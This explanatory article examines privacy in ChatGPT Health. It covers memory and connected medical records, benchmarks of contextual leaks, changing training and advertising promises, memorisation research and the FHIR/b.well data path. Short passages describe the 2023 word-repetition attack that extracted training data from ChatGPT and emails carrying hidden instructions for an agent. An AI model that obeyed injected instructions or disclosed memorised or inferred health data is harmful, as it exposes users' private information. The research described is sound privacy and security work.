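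They also used a language model to classify the entries. It labelled 41 percent as containing health disclosures, but more than 60 percent of those disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation that gave context to a health question. The model gave 82 percent of all entries its lowest privacy-risk score. About 4 percent, or 256 entries, received a high or extreme score, including some that named a clinic or a diagnosis.

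The histories ended in February 2026, before anyone could use connected data in ordinary chats, and the audit covered only the older saved memories. The newer system relies even less on requests. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a memory redesign, describes a background process that reviews many conversations to build a picture of the user. Users can read and correct a summary of that picture, but OpenAI says the summary may not include everything memory can draw on.

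### One lab result under both designs

Dana, an invented user, has connected her hospital's patient portal. A new result arrives, showing an HbA1c of 6.8 percent. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. A result of 6.5 percent or more is in the diabetes range, although doctors usually confirm it with a second test before making a diagnosis. Dana discusses the result with ChatGPT and says she wants to cut down on sugar.

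| Situation | January design | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks what the result means. | ChatGPT can read the record only in a Health chat. | ChatGPT can read it in any chat, asking first if she chose "Always ask". |
| The result arrives and Dana asks nothing. | OpenAI described no unprompted updates. | ChatGPT can send her an update. |
| She asks an ordinary chat for a restaurant. | The chat cannot read the result. | ChatGPT can use the result if it seems relevant, for instance to favour places with low-sugar dishes. |
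| ChatGPT remembers that she is cutting down on sugar. | The memory stays in Health. | The memory can shape later chats on any subject. |
| She asks for an email to her manager about a day off. | The chat knows nothing of the result unless she pastes it in. | ChatGPT could draw on the result or the memory, and should leave both out. |
| She asks ChatGPT to send a friend her meal plan. | An app that she has turned on in Health can receive relevant parts of the conversation. | ChatGPT runs an extra check before it shares health information through another plugin. |
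| She opens a temporary chat without personalisation. | The chat cannot read the result. | The chat uses neither plugins nor memory. |

The permission setting alone does not keep health information out of the restaurant suggestion. ChatGPT can favour low-sugar menus because it has read the lab result or because it remembers Dana's remark about sugar. If Health is set to "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading the lab result. The remark can still shape the suggestion without a prompt, because OpenAI describes app permissions as separate from memory.

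The information can also end up in web searches, because ChatGPT may use memory to write better ones. OpenAI gives the example of using dietary preferences in a restaurant search. That search might include a phrase such as "low sugar", though not the number 6.8.

If Dana is eating alone, all of this is probably what she wants. But if she is organising a dinner for six colleagues and forwards them ChatGPT's list, they might notice that every entry praises the sugar-free desserts, even if she doesn't. In terms of contextual integrity, the same fact is appropriate in the first conversation but not in the second, and ChatGPT has to distinguish the two using only a few lines of text.

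Memory may also make the result sound more certain than it is. Zaman and Hoque give examples of entries that turned a passing symptom into a lasting trait, such as "experiences a persistent dry cough". One borderline test could become "has diabetes". If a second test came back normal, the synced record would show it, but the memory might not change until Dana mentioned the new result or corrected the memory.

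### Experiments on assistants that remember too much

Several recent experiments have tested whether assistants with memory reveal facts in the wrong setting. None involved Health in ChatGPT, but the July redesign depends on the kind of judgement they tested.

The violation rates of up to 69 percent mentioned earlier come from CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues that gives each invented user more than 100 personal details. According to *Privacy Collapse*, the benchmark labels whether sharing each detail would be appropriate for each task, so researchers can count the violations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that many of the details make sense only alongside others, and that the results are hard to reproduce because the public version lacks labels for a large part of the data.

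*HEAMS* (2026), a more recent evaluation, compares ways of supplying memories to an assistant. It used 729 tasks with 1,914 details that the assistant should not share and 2,110 that it could.

| Setup in *HEAMS* | Forbidden details leaked | Permitted details included | Replies that were helpful and leaked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 26% | 33% |
| All details in the prompt | 51% | 97% | 29% |
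| Memory systems Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG | 46–53% | 78–96% | 23–27% |
| Memory system MilaMem | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 17% | 57% | 46% |

Without memory, the assistant leaked almost nothing but was often unhelpful. When the prompt included every detail, it was helpful 95 percent of the time but leaked about half of what it should have withheld. A recall policy that retrieved a detail only when the task needed it gave the best balance, though about a third of the tasks still produced at least one leak.

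OpenAI's relevance check sounds similar to that policy, but "relevant" is a looser test than "necessary". Dana's blood sugar is relevant to almost any question about food, but necessary for answering very few of them. If ChatGPT applies the looser test, it will probably bring in more health information than the *HEAMS* policy would allow. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it does.

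The dinner with colleagues is closer to the cases in *InferPriv* (2026), which tests whether someone else reading a reply could infer a sensitive fact that the reply doesn't state. A model might handle the constraints the user mentioned and then add accommodations that make sense only in light of a stored condition. A filter that searched Dana's restaurant list for "diabetes" or "6.8" would miss this kind of leak. Across five leading models, such leaks were substantially more common than outright disclosure, including when the system prompt contained an instruction to protect privacy.

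These results don't measure how often ChatGPT leaks private information. The users are invented, and researchers design the tasks to include facts that a model might wrongly share. Several experiments also give the model a whole set of memories at once, whereas ChatGPT selects which ones to retrieve. In most everyday chats, only the user reads the reply, so an unnecessary mention of blood sugar is annoying but doesn't reveal it to anyone else. The experiments are most relevant to text meant for other people, such as emails, forms, bookings and messages that an agent sends.

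They do give a reason to doubt that a capable model will reliably keep health information it has access to out of answers where it doesn't belong. OpenAI reports that physicians tested Health extensively before its release. It also says it runs red-team exercises, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail, but it has not published their results. When OpenAI introduced the new memory system, it named carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current as the three goals for its evaluations, but did not include leaving out facts where they don't belong.

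### Ways to keep health information apart

The Health Project keeps its separate memory, but only people who used the January version have this project. New users can create an ordinary project and choose project-only memory. Since 14 August, they can also apply this setting to an existing project if they haven't shared it. The change may take a few hours.

Project-only memory is stricter than the old one-way flow in that it blocks memories in both directions, but it doesn't keep connected data inside the project. If Dana discusses her HbA1c only in such a project, her remarks stay there, but ChatGPT can still read the result through the Health plugin in an ordinary chat.

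She could keep the result itself in the project by uploading a copy of the lab report there instead of connecting her hospital, but she would lose the automatic syncing and the charts.

A temporary chat is useful for a single question. Since 27 August, users have been able to choose whether the chat is personalised before sending the first message. Only a personalised temporary chat can use memories and plugins, so it may be able to read connected data. The August release notes described the unpersonalised version as the default, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says users can turn personalisation off, so it is worth checking the setting before typing.

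Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October, come closest to the old one-way flow. A locked chat can use regular memory, but new messages in it do not personalise other chats. It disappears from the normal chat history, and opening it requires a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication, which the January version of Health did not offer. ChatGPT may already have remembered what the user said before locking the chat, and after a permanent unlock it can use the whole conversation for memory again.

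The cleanest separation within ChatGPT is a second account. Since 30 October, the mobile apps have let people stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own chats, memory and settings. If Dana connected her hospital only to the second account, her everyday account would have neither the result nor the conversation about it. But she would have to remember to switch accounts, which brings back the extra step that OpenAI removed in July.

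According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Health is on by default for eligible teenagers, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off. Turning it off disconnects the teenager's health accounts and deletes the synced data, but existing chats remain, and the teenager can still ask general health questions. Parents can't read the teenager's Health conversations or connected data. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts, which removes the restriction, but the parent receives a notification if the teenager does it.

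### The check before another plugin receives health data

OpenAI also applies a safeguard when ChatGPT is about to take an action in another plugin that could disclose health information. In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Before sending it, ChatGPT checks that what it will share matches what the user asked for, and for some sensitive actions it may ask the user to confirm.

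OpenAI lists sharing health information among the actions that may need additional review, along with purchases and changes to account security. Under "Allow low-risk actions", a riskier action "may require confirmation or be denied", so users can't count on seeing a prompt every time. When ChatGPT does show an approval card, it describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can stop the action there.

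The check should catch obvious mismatches. If Dana asks ChatGPT to send her running partner a training plan and the draft has her full lab report attached, the attachment goes beyond the request. A sentence explaining that the plan includes walks after meals "because of your HbA1c" is harder to catch because it is part of the plan she asked ChatGPT to send. Even if ChatGPT removes the sentence, the walks may still suggest a blood-sugar problem to someone who knows why doctors recommend them. *InferPriv* found that models often leave clues like this, and a check that compares the message with the request could approve the message because it matches what Dana asked for.

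The check also has to work when the request is not genuine, for example when an email contains hidden instructions for ChatGPT. For messages that Dana did ask for, the most reliable protection is to choose "Always ask" for the plugin that sends them and read each draft before approving it.

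## What is excluded from model training and advertising

The permission settings control what data ChatGPT can read and where it can send that data. A separate promise covers whether OpenAI can use the data to train its models or target ads. OpenAI has reworded this promise twice since January.

### Three versions of the training promise

In January, OpenAI said it did not train its foundation models on conversations in the Health space, and its help page said the same of files and memories there. This promise covered a symptom that a tester typed into Health, even if the tester had not connected any records, but not one typed into an ordinary chat.

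Press coverage could make the promise sound broader. Goldman reported that OpenAI would not train its models on personal medical data, but left out the word "foundation" and the promise's limit to Health.

OpenAI also made a weaker statement on the January help page, in an answer about the health-privacy law HIPAA. It wrote that it did not train foundation models on personal health data in ChatGPT Health "by default". A default can usually be changed, but the page described no setting for doing so, and its other answers about training had no qualification. The wording may just have been careless.

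When OpenAI dropped the separate space in July, it said it would not train its foundation models on connected data or on conversations that used it, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". This promise applied in any chat, but it did not cover someone who discussed their depression without ChatGPT consulting their records. The same conversation would have been covered in the January space.

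The July rule also made it harder to tell which conversations were excluded from training. A chat about headaches was excluded if ChatGPT looked at the user's medication list while answering. Otherwise, the user's ordinary training setting applied. At first, most users saw a permission prompt when ChatGPT looked at the list. After the September change, people with new connections usually saw no prompt.

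In its 19 November notice, OpenAI kept the exclusion only for synced data. Depending on the user's settings, the company may use conversations that refer to the data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models.

### The same lab result in four places

Dana, the invented user from the previous section, has a synced HbA1c result of 6.8 percent. She asks ChatGPT about it, mentions that she is often thirsty, and says she wants to cut down on sugar. Each version of the promise applies differently to the resulting pieces of text.

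| Item | January, inside Health | From 23 July | Since 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The synced value | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| ChatGPT's reply quoting the value | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on the setting |
| Dana's typed remark about thirst | Excluded | Excluded if the conversation used connected data | Depends on the setting |
| A memory that she is cutting down on sugar | Excluded | Not mentioned in the promise | Depends on the setting |

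The reply to Dana might read, "Your HbA1c was 6.8 percent this week, up from 6.1 percent in May." That sentence contains the name of the test, both results and their approximate dates. If OpenAI trains on it, those facts enter the training data even if the record itself is excluded. The conversation may be more revealing than the record, because it also includes Dana's symptoms and what she plans to do about them.

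The exclusion still protects records that never come up in conversation. A synced history can contain hundreds of results and old prescriptions, and Dana may discuss only a few of them. Unfortunately, people tend to ask about the results that worry them most. They also don't fully control what comes up, since under the default permission setting ChatGPT can bring an old diagnosis into the conversation without asking first.

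Some derived content doesn't begin with a question. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, reports that the November expansion came with preventive-care reminders. ChatGPT uses Dana's records to produce both a reminder that she is due for a repeat HbA1c test and the explanation she gets when she taps a result in the Health tab. Both seem to fit the words "content derived from it", although OpenAI gives no examples of what the phrase covers.

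OpenAI also does not explain in the notice or on the help page how it handles data that ChatGPT reads but does not mention. The model receives the relevant records as text alongside the conversation. On a plain reading of the notice, that text is still synced data, so OpenAI would have to remove it before training on the rest of the conversation.

### What happened to people who did nothing

The model improvement setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. That statement doesn't mention the Go plan, but OpenAI's general rule is that it may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. Users who had never changed the setting therefore lost the exclusion on 19 November. Before then, they had no reason to turn the setting off to protect their connected data, because OpenAI had told them in July that it made no difference.

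OpenAI does not say whether the change applies to conversations from before 19 November. The new wording has no start date, so it could cover a chat from August in which ChatGPT discussed a biopsy, even though OpenAI was promising at the time not to train on that chat. When OpenAI changed permissions in September, it specified that the new default applied to new connections, but it made no similar statement about this change. A later section covers the legal limits on changing a promise about data already collected.

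Chats from the January design are now in the Health Project, which OpenAI says keeps the "segmented controls" of the old version. The example it gives is about memory and doesn't cover whether the old training promise still applies to those chats.

Opting out does not clearly solve this, because it applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Someone who opted out on 1 December cannot assume that a conversation from 25 November is excluded from training. Deleting an old chat before OpenAI uses it is safer, but the user cannot know whether OpenAI has already used it.

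In the notice, OpenAI commits to publishing each new version with its date. For material changes, the company says it "may" also send an email or notification. Neither the notice nor the current help page mentions a separate message about this change. The help page still includes the question "Is data connected in Health used to train models or target ads?", which OpenAI answered with "No" in early November. The current answer begins with the exclusion for synced data and explains the rule for conversations in the next paragraph, so someone who reads only the first sentence could easily think nothing has changed.

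OpenAI's explanation for the change takes up half a sentence of the notice: "To help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant".

### Exceptions to the opt-out

Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings > Data controls opts the whole account out of model training, on the web and on phones, and leaves saved chats in place. The main exception is feedback. If a user taps thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, a user who taps thumbs down because ChatGPT misread a lab result lets OpenAI train on the result, their symptoms and anything else discussed in that chat.

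Voice mode has its own control for sharing data for training. According to OpenAI's early-November help page, Health worked with voice, so anyone who describes their symptoms aloud has two controls to check.

Archived and locked chats follow the account's training setting, so OpenAI may train on a conversation that Dana has put behind a PIN. OpenAI does not use a temporary chat to improve models while it remains temporary, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Dana may therefore be able to ask about her synced result in a personalised temporary chat without making the conversation available for training. If she saves the chat to her history, the account's training setting applies to it again.

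### Uses other than training a foundation model

In January and July, OpenAI promised not to use ChatGPT Health conversations to train foundation models or target ads, but it did not rule out all other uses.

| Use of a Health conversation | Ruled out in January or July? | Controlled by the setting now? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a foundation model | Yes | Yes |
| Training a smaller model, such as a safety filter | No | Probably, since OpenAI now refers to "our models" |
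| Testing a model on real conversations | No | Unclear |
| People reading chats to improve models | No | Yes |
| People reading chats for abuse, support or legal reasons | No | No |
| Automated safety monitoring | No | No |
| Usage statistics from de-identified chats | No | Unclear |

The July promise covers only foundation models, so OpenAI could still use Health conversations to train smaller models, such as a filter that recognises signs of an overdose. It could do the same with synced records today, because the current exclusion has the same limit. OpenAI has not said that it trains smaller models on either kind of data. A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't reproduce anyone's medical history, so it poses less privacy risk than a model that writes text. Someone at OpenAI may still need to handle the training examples, though.

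Evaluation means running a finished model on test questions and scoring its answers. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so the model cannot memorise the test. But engineers use the scores to decide what to change next, so the test data has some indirect influence. The health evaluations OpenAI describes use realistic scenarios and scoring guides developed with physicians. OpenAI does not say whose data the physicians used when they tested Health before its release.

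OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix product problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out removes only the last reason. On the same page, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want it to review or use. This advice is awkward because the company also invites people to connect their medical records. Staff access is also a confidentiality risk, as discussed in a later section.

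Safety monitoring continues regardless of the user's choices. The notice lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse among the uses of Health data. Turning off memory does not disable safety features that use limited context in rare, high-risk situations.

OpenAI has relied on usage analysis since the launch. It based its January estimate of how many people ask health questions on de-identified conversations, and it must have had some way to count health conversations inside and outside the Health space to produce its July figure for testers' behaviour. Neither count conflicted with its promise not to train on Health conversations.

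### Why training on health conversations is a privacy risk

A model trained on a private conversation may later repeat part of it to someone else. Researchers call it memorisation when a model has learned a particular piece of training text, and extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce it.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the company's models do not store copies of their training data. It compares them to a teacher who can explain ideas without reproducing the original materials word for word. A model contains numbers, not documents, but those numbers can be enough to reproduce some passages exactly. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

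Memorisation follows from how training works. For a text made up of words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, training adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each word a high probability based on the words before it. General knowledge of English helps with "drink plenty of", because "water" is a likely next word. No general rule predicts the number that follows "Dana's HbA1c was". To do well on that sentence, the model has to learn Dana's number.

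In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues called a string "*k*-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. For a private conversation, the worrying case is *k* = 1, where the string appears in only one document. Carlini's team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. Of these, 604 were copied from the training data. Some contained names or contact details, and some came from a single document.

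Later safety training did not remove the problem. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes began producing passages from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the attack relied on a specific quirk, so these figures don't apply to today's ChatGPT. The attack still shows that a model can look safe in ordinary use while containing training text that an unusual prompt can extract.

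Both teams confirmed that the model had copied text by finding the same text on the internet or in public datasets. Outsiders have no copy of ChatGPT's private conversations, so if the model produced a plausible account of someone's kidney failure, they would struggle to tell whether it was real.

Other experiments suggest that the risk for any one conversation is small. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once. Most health conversations happen only once, so they resemble the second case. Eric Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions. Simple methods recovered little, but the researchers warned that better attacks might recover more.

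Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested strong versions of these attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is only partly reassuring, because production models are far larger and larger models generally memorise more.

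Repetition is a particular concern with chronic illness. Someone with Crohn's disease may describe the same operation, drugs and side effects in dozens of chats over several years, and ChatGPT may restate them in its replies, drawing on memory and synced records. Software that deletes exact duplicates would miss much of this repetition because the wording varies, so the training data would still contain the same unusual combination of facts many times. The risk is much lower for someone who asks once about a sore throat.

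### What filtering and de-identification can do

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals. Removing information before training is the better protection, because a model can't learn it from data that doesn't contain it. A model trained to refuse may still have learned the information, and a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT got around this kind of training.

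OpenAI does not publish how much its filters miss. At ChatGPT's scale, even a very good filter misses a lot. A filter that caught 99 percent of names would miss 10,000 in a million conversations that each contained one name.

Health conversations can also identify people without naming them. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to uniquely identify 87 percent of people in the United States. A chat might mention a 43-year-old school bus driver in a small town who has Addison's disease, a rare hormone disorder. People at the school could recognise her, but a filter for names, phone numbers and email addresses would remove nothing. Removing her job, town and disease would protect her much better, but the conversation would lose much of what makes it useful for training.

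OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep chats longer if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account.

Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee by adding carefully measured noise during training. Suppose two collections of training data, *D* and *D*′, differ by one example. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

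P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

If ε is small and δ is tiny, including Dana's conversation in training barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters released in 2025, met this standard with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of text. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the company said that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee is weaker for a person whose story appears in many sequences, so the patient with Crohn's disease would get less protection than Dana. OpenAI mentions filtering and removing duplicates when it describes its safeguards, but not differential privacy.

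### Do real conversations make health answers better?

Probably, at least for some kinds of question. Real patients leave out important details, confuse drug names and ask about three problems at once. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician at OpenAI, told reporters in July that the company had to test situations that were "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified", according to Fierce Healthcare. She was talking about evaluation, but the same argument applies to training, since a model trained only on tidy questions may handle untidy ones badly.

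Connected records strengthen the argument. A drug can stay on a synced list after the patient has stopped taking it, and different hospitals may record the same condition differently. When a user writes, "No, I came off that in March," the correction shows where ChatGPT relied too heavily on the record. Physicians can invent such cases but may not think of all the ways real records go wrong. Better answers would also help people who never share anything themselves, including those who have trouble getting a doctor's appointment.

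OpenAI's results show that it could make considerable progress without training on conversations that used connected data, which makes it harder to argue that it needed this data from everyone. By January, its physicians had given feedback on model outputs more than 600,000 times. In July, while OpenAI was still promising to exclude those conversations from training, it called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet for health. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president for health products, told reporters that its latest models recommended emergency care in more than 99 percent of the evaluation cases that called for it. These are the company's own tests, and they may miss problems that real records cause.

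OpenAI also had other ways to collect real conversations, such as asking users to donate individual ones, perhaps after showing them exactly what it would keep. This would have produced less data and a less representative sample, because volunteers might differ from other patients and a rare disease might attract only a handful of them. Those are real drawbacks, but the November change put the burden on people who had connected their records under a stronger promise. The benefit of training on real conversations is a good reason to ask those people for permission, but a much weaker reason to include them by default.

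### Advertising

OpenAI has narrowed its promise about ads, along with its promise about training. In January, it said it did not use conversations, memories or files in Health for ads, and did not show ads there. In July, it said it would not target ads using connected data or conversations that used that data. In its current notice and help page, OpenAI rules out only ad targeting based on synced data.

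The new sentence about conversations lets OpenAI use them to improve models. It doesn't mention ads, so it doesn't permit OpenAI to target ads with Dana's conversation. But the explicit ban on doing so is gone, leaving only OpenAI's general policy on ads in ChatGPT.

Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus* described OpenAI's ad policy as of spring 2026. OpenAI was testing ads with logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States, while Plus and Pro users saw none. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and mental health.

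A rule about where ads can appear doesn't determine what information OpenAI can use to choose them. If Dana is on the Free plan and asks about her HbA1c, the February rule should keep ads out of that conversation. A week later, she asks for a cake recipe, and ChatGPT remembers that she is cutting down on sugar. Recipes aren't a sensitive topic, so an ad could appear, and one for a sugar substitute would suit both the recipe and the memory. OpenAI's current promise about synced data rules out using her synced value of 6.8 percent to choose that ad, but not using the memory, even though Dana would never have mentioned sugar without the lab result. Whether OpenAI would choose an ad this way depends on its ad system and her settings.

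OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. This does not rule out targeted ads, because OpenAI can decide who sees an ad for low-sugar products without giving the advertiser any conversations. A user who clicks on the ad may still reveal an interest in low-sugar food to the advertiser, and placing an order would also reveal the user's name and address.

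Under the US privacy policy of 30 April, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what people buy from them, for purposes that include measuring how well ads work. If a Free user bought a blood-glucose meter from an advertiser, OpenAI could learn about the purchase even if the user had never connected a medical record. The exclusion for synced data would not apply, because the information came from the advertiser.

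Privacy advocates told The Record that advertising may give OpenAI an incentive to profit from health data, but that incentive doesn't show that OpenAI uses illness to choose ads. Where ads are available, users can manage ad personalisation. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't change the ad controls, so a Free or Go user who wants to limit both model training and ad personalisation has to check two settings.

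## How medical records reach ChatGPT and what gets deleted

OpenAI excludes synced records from training and ad targeting, but it has to keep a copy so that ChatGPT can answer questions. The copy comes from a hospital's record system. In January, it reached OpenAI through a company called b.well Connected Health. Users can delete the copy in a few taps, but whatever ChatGPT has already written about it remains.

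### From the hospital to the chat

Suppose Dana's hospital uses MyChart, the patient portal that comes with Epic's record software. Her records reach ChatGPT as follows:

1. Dana opens the Health tab and searches for her hospital. ChatGPT may also suggest a connection during a chat, for instance if she asks about a recent One Medical visit.
2. She logs in on the hospital's own page. ChatGPT never receives her password, according to MyChart's *How do I give an app access to my health information*.
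3. If she can also see a child's record, she picks whose information to share.
4. She reads how the app uses information, then chooses which types to share and for how long.
5. She confirms, and the hospital's system issues a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key to her record.
6. The intermediary uses the token to collect the records and passes them to OpenAI.
7. When Dana asks a question, ChatGPT gives the relevant parts to the model.

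The token lets the hospital cut off one app without making Dana change her password. Until the token expires, whoever holds it can keep fetching her records. b.well's *Privacy and Security Statement* (2026) lists tokens among the data the company links to each person.

The privacy information in the fourth step is only as reliable as the developer's answers. Cleveland Clinic's *How to allow a third-party app to access your health record* explains that this information comes from a questionnaire the developer fills out about how the app makes money, whether it shares data and whether users can delete their data. The guide also shows what patients see when a developer hasn't completed the questionnaire.

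### FHIR and the duty to release records

The interface in the sixth step follows a standard called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, or FHIR (pronounced "fire"). FHIR breaks a medical record into small units of fixed types. A lab value is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a doctor's note usually travels as a DocumentReference. Dana's HbA1c would be an Observation with a standard code for the test (4548-4), the value 6.8, the unit and the date. To get her lab results, a program sends the hospital's server a request along these lines:

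`Observation?patient=dana&category=laboratory`

The server returns every matching unit. MITRE's *ONC Certification Program* notes that a common set of data and requests makes combining records from several places much simpler. Without that common set, OpenAI or its supplier would need a custom connection for each brand of record software.

Hospitals offer this interface largely because of federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires developers of certified record software to publish interfaces that other programs can use "without special effort". The federal health-technology office, ONC, turned this requirement into a certification rule based on FHIR. The rule covers only reading records (ONC fact sheet, 2020), so a hospital can comply without letting any app change them. ONC's *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2025) requires certified software to be able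 to return a single patient's data for every data type in the adopted standard.

ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* says that the office does not itself require developers to seek certification. But hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so the big vendors have little choice but to seek it.

A second rule, HIPAA, applies to the hospital itself and gives patients a right to their own records, including the right to have them sent to an app. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2019) said in an FAQ that a provider generally may not refuse because it is worried about what the app will do with the data, as long as it can readily produce the records in the format the app uses. A hospital that thinks OpenAI's privacy terms are poor can warn Dana, but it usually can't refuse to send her records.

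A federal court narrowed this right in January 2020, in *Ciox Health v. Azar*, and HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs* now carries a warning about the change. The ruling matters little here because it still lets patients have an electronic copy of their electronic health record sent to someone else.

These rules exist because hospitals and software vendors had often made it hard for patients to move their records. Without them, a hospital that wanted to keep patients from leaving could cite privacy as a reason to refuse. The drawback is that nobody with medical or technical training has to approve the app. Dana approves it herself on a login screen, and HIPAA stops protecting the copy of her records once the hospital has released it to an app like ChatGPT.

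### What b.well does

In January, OpenAI named b.well as its partner for medical records. In a press release the same day, b.well (2026) said its network reached more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, labs and other sources. Those numbers describe the whole network, not the records that ChatGPT users can connect.

b.well also prepares the data. Its software tidies records from several hospitals and combines them into a form that suits a language model. According to the release, it can handle free text as well as coded values, including progress notes, discharge summaries and insurance coverage. The release does not specify which of these OpenAI requests.

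b.well did more than pass records through. On the January help page, which was still online in June, OpenAI told users that disconnecting their medical records would delete them from b.well, so b.well must have been keeping a copy.

b.well's statement for people who reach it through another firm's product took effect on 18 February. It allows b.well to use personal information to make connections, fix errors, improve its services and produce anonymised statistics, within the limits of its contract with that firm. b.well may share the data with its suppliers, some of which may have access to personal information, and it publishes a list of these suppliers. It promises not to use the data for other purposes unless the firm authorises this and the user consents.

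The contract between OpenAI and b.well therefore matters more than the statement, but neither company has published it. b.well also tells people to exercise their privacy rights through their account with its customer, in this case OpenAI, so Dana would have to ask OpenAI to delete b.well's copy.

The statement gives no retention period. The periods in b.well's *Privacy Policy* (2025) don't apply to ChatGPT, because that policy covers only b.well's own-brand app and excludes people who use a customer's product. Under it, b.well deletes data from closed accounts after 30 days and from dormant accounts after 10 years.

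### Does b.well still carry the connection?

b.well probably still connects medical records to ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not confirmed this since the relaunch. OpenAI does not name b.well in the July announcement, on the current help page or in the November notice. The omission from the notice is only weak evidence that b.well is no longer involved, because OpenAI describes its suppliers there only by type, such as hosting and customer service.

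After the July launch, Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* still described b.well as OpenAI's "data connectivity partner". Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare companies, may have been repeating what OpenAI said in January.

Within days of announcing Health, OpenAI bought Torch, a startup that combined lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI acquires healthcare startup Torch to build out ChatGPT Health* cites a reported price of about $100 million. Torch's team could have built a replacement for b.well, but OpenAI has not announced one. Rebuilding connections to thousands of hospitals in six months would have been a lot of work for little visible benefit.

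Users may be able to check b.well's role themselves in MyChart, where the "Manage My Linked Apps and Devices" page lists the apps a patient has authorised. If b.well appears there after someone connects ChatGPT, it is still involved.

In January, OpenAI promised that disconnecting would remove records from b.well. It now promises to delete synced data from "OpenAI's systems", which on a plain reading does not include b.well's copy. OpenAI may well still tell b.well to delete the records, but it no longer says so.

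### How much each source sends

Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for a particular purpose and keeping it only as long as that purpose requires. In January, OpenAI required this of the outside apps it allowed into Health. It was much less strict about medical records. On its help page that month, it warned that these could include "anything that's in your record" and advised people to connect them only if they were comfortable with that.

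| Source | What the user can choose | What may arrive as well |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Health or Health Connect | Categories of data, such as sleep or heart rate | Readings that other apps have stored in those categories |
| Hospital portal | Which hospital to connect and, on some portals, which types of information and for how long | Everything else of the chosen types, and new entries while access lasts |
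| One Medical or Function Health | Whether to connect | OpenAI does not describe a finer choice |
| Uploaded file or typed message | The exact page or number | Anything else on the page |

Someone who wants help with their sleep can share only sleep data from a phone and change this later in the phone's settings. Even the best portal screen offers less precise choices, because each type of record covers every illness a person has had. For example, "Medications" includes both an antibiotic for a sore throat and a drug for HIV.

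Limiting how long access lasts is also a form of minimisation. MyChart gives one hour, one day and one year as examples. With a year's access, the app may receive anything that doctors add in that time, including results for an illness that Dana doesn't yet know she has. A day's access would give ChatGPT a snapshot of her records, which is enough for a question about one blood test, though she would have to reconnect for it to get new results.

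Uploading a single lab report shares the least data, but the model improvement setting applies to the uploaded report, unlike a synced record. It is probably best to turn the setting off before uploading.

### Sharing a cholesterol result without psychiatric notes

Suppose Dana wants ChatGPT to see her cholesterol but not the notes from two years of psychiatric treatment at the same hospital. If the hospital's portal lets her choose which types of information to share, she can leave test results selected and deselect clinical notes. According to MyChart, the app then receives only the types she approved. Not every hospital offers this choice, and OpenAI doesn't mention it on the help page, so she could easily miss it.

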